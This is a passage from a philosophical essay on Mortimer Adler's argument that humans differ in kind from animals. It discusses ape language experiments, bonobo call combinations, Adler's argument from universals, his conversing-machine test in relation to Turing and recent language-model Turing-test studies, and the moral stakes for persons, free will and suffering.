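Griffin objected that the study shows only that Nim did not learn to use sentences. Nim had many teachers, few of whom stayed long enough to bond closely with him, and the training might not have led to grammar in any case. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from one chimpanzee, but the films of Washoe make it harder to blame the result on Nim's upbringing alone.

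### Descriptions and imperceptible things

The Premacks also tested whether Sarah could learn a name from a description. They introduced a new piece for "brown" in the sentence "Brown color of chocolate", with no chocolate in sight. Sarah already knew the other words. When the trainers later told her to take brown, she picked the brown disk from a set of four.

So Sarah had learned a name from other words, which Adler said had never happened. Her achievement was modest, because she had seen brown things before and needed only to connect the new piece with her memory of chocolate. The child in Adler's best example, the one about kindergarten, has to do more than this and put together an idea of a place she has never seen.

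Griffin describes a similar case, in which trainers taught a chimpanzee named Ally signs for ten English words he already understood, without showing him the objects. Ally then used the signs correctly for the objects. This shows that a chimpanzee can learn a new name for a thing while it is absent. But the trainers gave Ally a second name for something familiar, rather than a description of something new.

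There is less evidence about imperceptible things, among which Adler counted good and bad. The Gardners reported that Washoe had signed "Naomi good", which they took to describe a person. Terrace and colleagues doubted such interpretations after watching a film in which a teacher drilled Washoe in signing "stupid". Washoe mostly copied the sign, and the exchange ended once she had produced both "stupid" and her own name. To show that she understood the word, she would have needed to apply it to new cases without being prompted.

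Sarah's word for "same" is a more interesting candidate. She learned it with pairs of matching objects and later applied it to sentences, judging "Apple is red" to be the same as "Red color of apple" but different from "Apple is round". Her test resembles Lashley's example of the English and German sentences, except that her matching sentences shared the pieces for "apple" and "red", so she could have compared the pieces without comparing the meanings. A pair of sentences with no pieces in common would have been a much stronger test.

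### Apes without human teachers

Washoe adopted an infant named Loulis, who began to make hand gestures without specific human training. Savage-Rumbaugh, McDonald and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether he understood what the gestures referred to. His case bears on Adler's question about one chimpanzee teaching another, and it casts doubt on Adler's later claim that older chimpanzees never pass on their vocabulary. But it does not show that Loulis had learned names rather than movements.

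Research on bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, has given a more systematic answer to Adler's question about wild apes. In *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025) studied how wild bonobos combine calls. A combination is compositional if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts. In the trivial form, the meanings add up, so a French baker is both French and a baker. In the nontrivial form, one part modifies the other, so a bad baker is bad at baking but not necessarily a bad person.

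Berthet and colleagues recorded what was happening around each call and how other bonobos reacted, and used this to estimate what the calls meant. Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language* roughly translates a peep as "I would like to" and a whistle as "let's stay together." The researchers then compared the meanings of combinations with those of their parts. They found four compositional combinations, three of them nontrivial, and every type of call appeared in at least one.

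This is evidence that wild apes have something like sentence structure, but it does not show that they have names. A peep seems to express a wish rather than name an object, and Adler could still treat each combination as a signal of what is likely to happen next. The study also inferred meanings from context, so it leaves open what the bonobos understand. It did not test whether they can learn from descriptions or refer to imperceptible things.

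Even so, the finding is awkward for Adler's idea that other animals totally lack syntactical speech. In the University of Zurich's *Bonobos combine calls* (2025), Townsend suggests that the ancestors of humans and bonobos were already combining calls in this way at least seven million years ago. If so, one ingredient of human speech is much older than speech, and an animal can have it without the others. Adler could still call the full set of ingredients uniquely human, but his case for a difference in kind would then rest mainly on the ability to think and talk about things that nobody can perceive.

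## Whether the difference is superficial or radical, and what follows

If Adler was right that humans have conceptual thought and other animals lack it altogether, the difference is one in kind, but it could still be superficial. All sides agreed that conceptual thought requires a brain, but they disagreed about whether the brain alone is enough. If it is, Adler thought, the greater size and complexity of the human brain would explain the difference, which would be superficial. If it is not, something immaterial must also be involved, and the difference is radical.

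In *Is Intellect Immaterial?*, an excerpt from his 1990 book, Adler (2010) argued that people cannot think conceptually without their brains, but that they do not think with their brains the way they see with their eyes. He rejected two more extreme views. One was René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances, like a rower and a rowboat. Adler objected that tiredness, drugs and brain injuries affect the mind, whereas a rower can swim away unharmed from a sinking boat. The other was that the words "mind" and "brain" mean the same thing. Adler replied that if a surgeon described the exposed brain of a conscious patient while the patient described the room, they would be describing different things.

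### The argument from universals

Adler took his main argument from Aristotle and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas:

1. Concepts are universal. The concept of a dog applies to any dog, whatever its breed, size or colour.
2. Whatever exists in matter is particular. Any triangle that someone draws has a definite size and shape.
3. Therefore concepts do not exist in matter.
4. Concepts are acts of the power of conceptual thought, so that power is immaterial too, and the brain is not sufficient for it.

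Adler thought that mental images are as particular as drawings. Nobody can picture a triangle without a definite shape, yet people understand what all triangles have in common. He accepted the brain as the explanation for perception, memory and imagination because they deal only with particular things.

Economos agreed that universals are not material objects, but denied that a brain must contain one to think of it. A speaker who says "dog" twice makes two particular sounds, both tokens of the same word. In the same way, she suggested, people think of universals through particular brain states. She also rejected the fourth step. She saw no obvious reason why a material brain could not produce something immaterial, such as a concept, if an immaterial power can make a body speak.

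Her comparison with words exposes an ambiguity. One thing can be both particular in how it exists, as material things are, and universal in what it applies to, as concepts are. The figure of a man on a lavatory door is a single piece of plastic that stands for men in general. Adler could reply that it does so only because people with concepts interpret it, and nobody interprets a brain state. Materialists do need to explain how a brain state can be about anything, but Adler had already accepted that the brain can produce perceptual abstractions, which are also about things. He needed a further reason why it cannot produce thoughts about things in general, and the argument does not include one.

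In *A Philosophical Problem to Be Solved*, Adler (1993) raised another difficulty for his own view. Exceptional intellectual talent seems to run in families, but genes are material, so on his view they cannot strengthen an immaterial power. He offered a set of the Great Books for the best solution and received about thirty entries. The winner, Robert Kohn, a lawyer for a software company, proposed that everyone has the same intellectual powers but that some brains support the use of those powers better than others. Aquinas had given a similar answer. It is consistent, but it attributes all differences in reasoning ability to the brain, so the intellect explains only why people can reason at all.

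Even if a larger brain is not enough, the missing factor could be a physical feature that other animals lack. Adler left this possibility open, and he mentioned both Broca's area and the different functions of the brain's two hemispheres.

### Why Adler turned to machines

Adler did not expect the argument from universals to persuade materialists. In his fourth lecture he relied more on a challenge from Descartes, who had claimed that no machine could ever reply appropriately to everything people said to it. A machine that could do so would prove Descartes wrong. Adler thought that only such a machine could settle the matter, not neurologists or zoologists.

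Adler argued that even if neurologists one day described everything the brain does during conceptual thought, they would show only that thought depends on the brain, which he already accepted. He said the same about injuries that destroy understanding and about infants who begin to talk only once their brains have grown. He thought neurologists would have to assume that materialism is true to conclude that nothing besides the brain is involved.

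This standard is too strict. Nobody can rule out an undetectable extra factor in melting ice either, yet Adler accepted that molecular motion fully explains melting. He had also used Ockham's rule to deny concepts to animals, and by the same rule, neurologists should not add an immaterial factor without need. His only reason for treating thought differently was the argument from universals, so his case against neurology is no stronger than that argument.

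The American researcher John Lilly hoped to converse with bottlenose dolphins, whose brains are nearly as large relative to their bodies as human brains are. Adler agreed that a real conversation would prove that dolphins have conceptual thought. But it would not show whether a sufficiently large brain was enough to produce that thought or whether dolphins also had an immaterial factor.

A machine would be different because its builders would know everything that went into it. In *The Challenge to the Computer* (Adler, 2008), a reprint of a text from the 1960s, Adler wrote that crediting a conversing machine with an immaterial factor would involve "an invocation of ghosts or pixies". If such a machine existed, matter would be enough for conceptual thought, and he would have to look for the error in his argument from universals. He concluded that the difference between humans and other animals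 would then be superficial.

This last step goes too far. Adler did not require the machine to work as a brain does. A machine that could converse would refute his claim that concepts cannot exist in matter, and so remove his reason for positing an immaterial factor in humans. But it would not show that a difference in degree explains human thought, because the human brain might still owe its powers to a structure that no other animal has.

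A failed attempt would prove less than a successful one, because engineers could always blame the design and try again. Adler borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a hypothesis gains credibility each time it survives a test that could have refuted it. Repeated failures would therefore make a radical difference more credible but never prove it. In his 1967 Aspen lecture, *The difference of man and the difference it makes*, Adler expected a decisive answer within 50 to 150 years.

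### What the machine had to do

Adler thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to answer. He asked instead for a machine that could converse in an ordinary language such as English, on any subject and with the unpredictable turns of human conversation. Its makers could not prepare all its replies in advance. They could give it some "infant programming", like the connections a baby is born with, but it had to learn English and how to use it.

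Adler took the form of the test from the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. Turing then replaces the man with a machine.

Adler misreported this game. He had both hidden players trying to avoid detection, whereas in Turing's version only the man, or the machine that replaces him, tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Adler also assumed that interrogators can do no better than guess, so that a machine passes if they are right half the time, but Turing asked only whether they would be wrong as often with the machine as with the man. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that the figures often attached to Turing's test, five minutes and 70 per cent, come from his separate prediction about machines around the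 year 2000.

Adler told his Aspen audience that Turing thought it could be proved mathematically that such a machine could be built. Turing's mathematical argument was narrower, that one digital computer with enough storage and speed can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. He believed that some computer could play the game well, but he did not claim to have proved it.

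Adler also wrongly insisted that Turing's machine would not be a programmed computer. Turing allowed only digital computers to play the imitation game, and asked whether one could succeed with "an appropriate programme". Even the childlike machine he proposed to educate was to run a programme.

This mistake matters because Adler's main reasons for expecting failure depended on it. In *Angelism and Politics* (Adler, 2019), the outline of a 1982 lecture, he argued that however many answers programmers prepared, an interrogator could always ask one more question. In *Computers and Robots* (Adler, 2014), first published in 1985, he argued that long conversations are unpredictable and that nobody can program the unpredictable. Both arguments work against a machine with a stock of prepared replies, but not against a program that learns and composes new ones. In 1982 he admitted that machines might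 someday learn in this way, but thought it highly unlikely.

In *Intellect*, Adler promised to admit he was wrong if anyone built a machine that could converse with a human being. He thought this "highly improbable" but not impossible, and urged engineers to keep trying. He also suggested a simpler test, in which someone has one long typed conversation with a person and another with a machine, and tries to tell them apart. In a television interview about the book, reprinted as *Firing Line* (Buckley, 2004), he said "I'd tear it all up" if he talked to a hidden neighbour on a ship for two hours a day over two months and could not tell whether the neighbour was a machine.

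### How present machines compare

Large language models learn to produce language from statistical patterns in text and from feedback. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) analysed 1,023 games in which an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. When the model GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture, interrogators chose it over the human 73 per cent of the time. Without this persona, the figure was 36 per cent. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23 per cent of the time, so they were not merely guessing.

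A test in Finnish gave a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final answers were correct in 17 games and wrong in 16, and they were undecided in three. Machines have done less well in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judging spoken dialogues were correct about 73 per cent of the time. But Turing and Adler both specified typed messages so that tone of voice would not count.

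Language models meet most of Adler's conditions. The interrogators could ask anything, and nobody had written the replies in advance. The models also learned their language, as Adler required. They learned it from text, but he did not require a machine to learn as a child does, among speakers. The main shortfall is the length of the conversations. The median game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes, whereas Adler's voyage would involve about 120 hours.

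A longer game would make disguise harder, but it would not necessarily be a better test of conceptual thought. Jones and Bergen's persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate by changing how it presented itself, without teaching it new concepts. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something any AI should know, they tended to be right. Over two months, interrogators might identify a machine because it displayed too much knowledge, which would hardly show that it lacked concepts.

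A machine's abilities with language are better evidence than whether it can pass for human. Language models can discuss justice and infinity, use a new word after reading its definition, and write complete sentences with "if" and "not". Adler had asked for these abilities in chimpanzees. In the 1960s he also wrote that a robot able to converse in English would deserve credit for conceptual thought on the same grounds as a human. Machines have met these standards, although these studies did not include the two-month version.

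Adler could object that language models have only borrowed the concepts of the people who wrote their training text. But children also learn to talk from people who already have concepts, and he did not think this made the children's concepts borrowed.

In his 1982 outline, Adler makes a different objection, that a computer's simulation of thought is "only a counterfeit" because the computer does not experience what it seems to think. If so, a machine could pass his test without thinking, and he could not consistently treat the test as decisive. In *Intellect* he kept the test, promising to admit his error if a machine could converse, even though he expected future machines to lack consciousness.

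### Persons, things and free will

Adler thought morality depended on the answer too. Western law distinguishes persons, who have rights, from things, which people may own and use. In his final lecture, Adler argued from the moral premise that we must not treat persons merely as means, and the factual premise that humans are persons and other animals are not. He thought the factual premise requires a difference in kind. If humans merely have more of what other animals have, no sharp line separates persons from things, and some humans have much more of it than others.

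He argued that, on that basis, superior humans could justify treating inferior ones as people now treat animals. At Aspen he read a passage from his book describing an overcrowded future in which a scientific elite considers exterminating the less able half of humanity. He asked what would be wrong with this in principle if humans differ from animals only in degree.

A superficial difference in kind might be enough to avoid this conclusion. Lilly and the philosophers Michael Scriven and Wilfrid Sellars treated the ability to converse as the mark of a person, however a being comes to have it. Lilly expected talking dolphins to need legal and medical protection. Adler accepted that this criterion would preserve a line between persons and things, though dolphins or robots might turn out to count as persons.

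But Adler thought that persons in the full sense also need free will. In *Mortimer Adler lectures; The difference it makes, part 2*, he argued that moral responsibility requires free choice, and that free choice requires a kind of causation not found in physical things. On this account, if the brain is sufficient for thought, humans have no free choice. Many philosophers disagree and hold that people choose freely when they act on their own reasons without compulsion, even if those reasons operate through the brain. On their view, humans would still be morally responsible even if a machine could converse.

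Some people defend human equality simply by saying that humans should favour their own species. Adler replied that a slaveholder can just as easily favour his own supposedly superior group. This is a good reply to anyone who offers no reason for favouring one group over another.

Adler's argument does not answer the view, which Jeremy Bentham defended in the eighteenth century, that the capacity to suffer is what matters. On this view, greater intelligence gives an elite no right to hurt people who can suffer as much as its own members can. This principle protects the less able even if humans differ from other animals only in degree. Adler's argument assumes that our superiority justifies how we now treat animals. Someone who starts from suffering can reject that assumption and conclude that we should treat animals better, rather than that we may treat some humans worse.

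The view even gives Adler the sharp line he wanted. By his definition, beings that can suffer at all differ in kind from those that cannot, but many animals are on the same side of the line as humans. Adler could object that a ban on causing suffering does not obviously rule out painless killing, which his imagined elite might choose. A defender of the view would need to add that killing also wrongs people by depriving them of their future lives.

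Humans who lack speech are a harder problem for Adler. If only conversation makes someone a person, then infants and some people with severe intellectual disabilities are not persons. Adler answered that all humans have the same powers by nature, in different degrees, even if some cannot use them. This is plausible for an infant who will learn to talk, or an adult who has lost speech after a stroke. It is less plausible for someone whose brain never develops enough for speech, especially since Adler inferred mental powers from behaviour.

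An immaterial intellect would help Adler here, because he could say that a person without the necessary brain development has the intellect but cannot use it. If the brain is sufficient for thought, he loses this answer, and such a person lacks the power. The capacity to suffer protects infants and most people with severe disabilities either way, because it does not depend on speech.
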